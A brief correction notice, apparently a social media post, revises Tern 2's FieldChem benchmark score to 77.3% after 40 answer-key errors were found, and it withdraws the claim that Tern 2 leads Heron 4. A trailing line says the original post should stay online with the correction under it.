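> Correction: Tern 2 scores 77.3% on FieldChem, not 74.0%, because 40 stored answers were wrong. Heron 4 scores 77.5% on the corrected test, so we withdraw our claim that Tern 2 leads. Full notice: [link]

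The original post should stay online, so that anyone who follows an old link to it can find the correction underneath.
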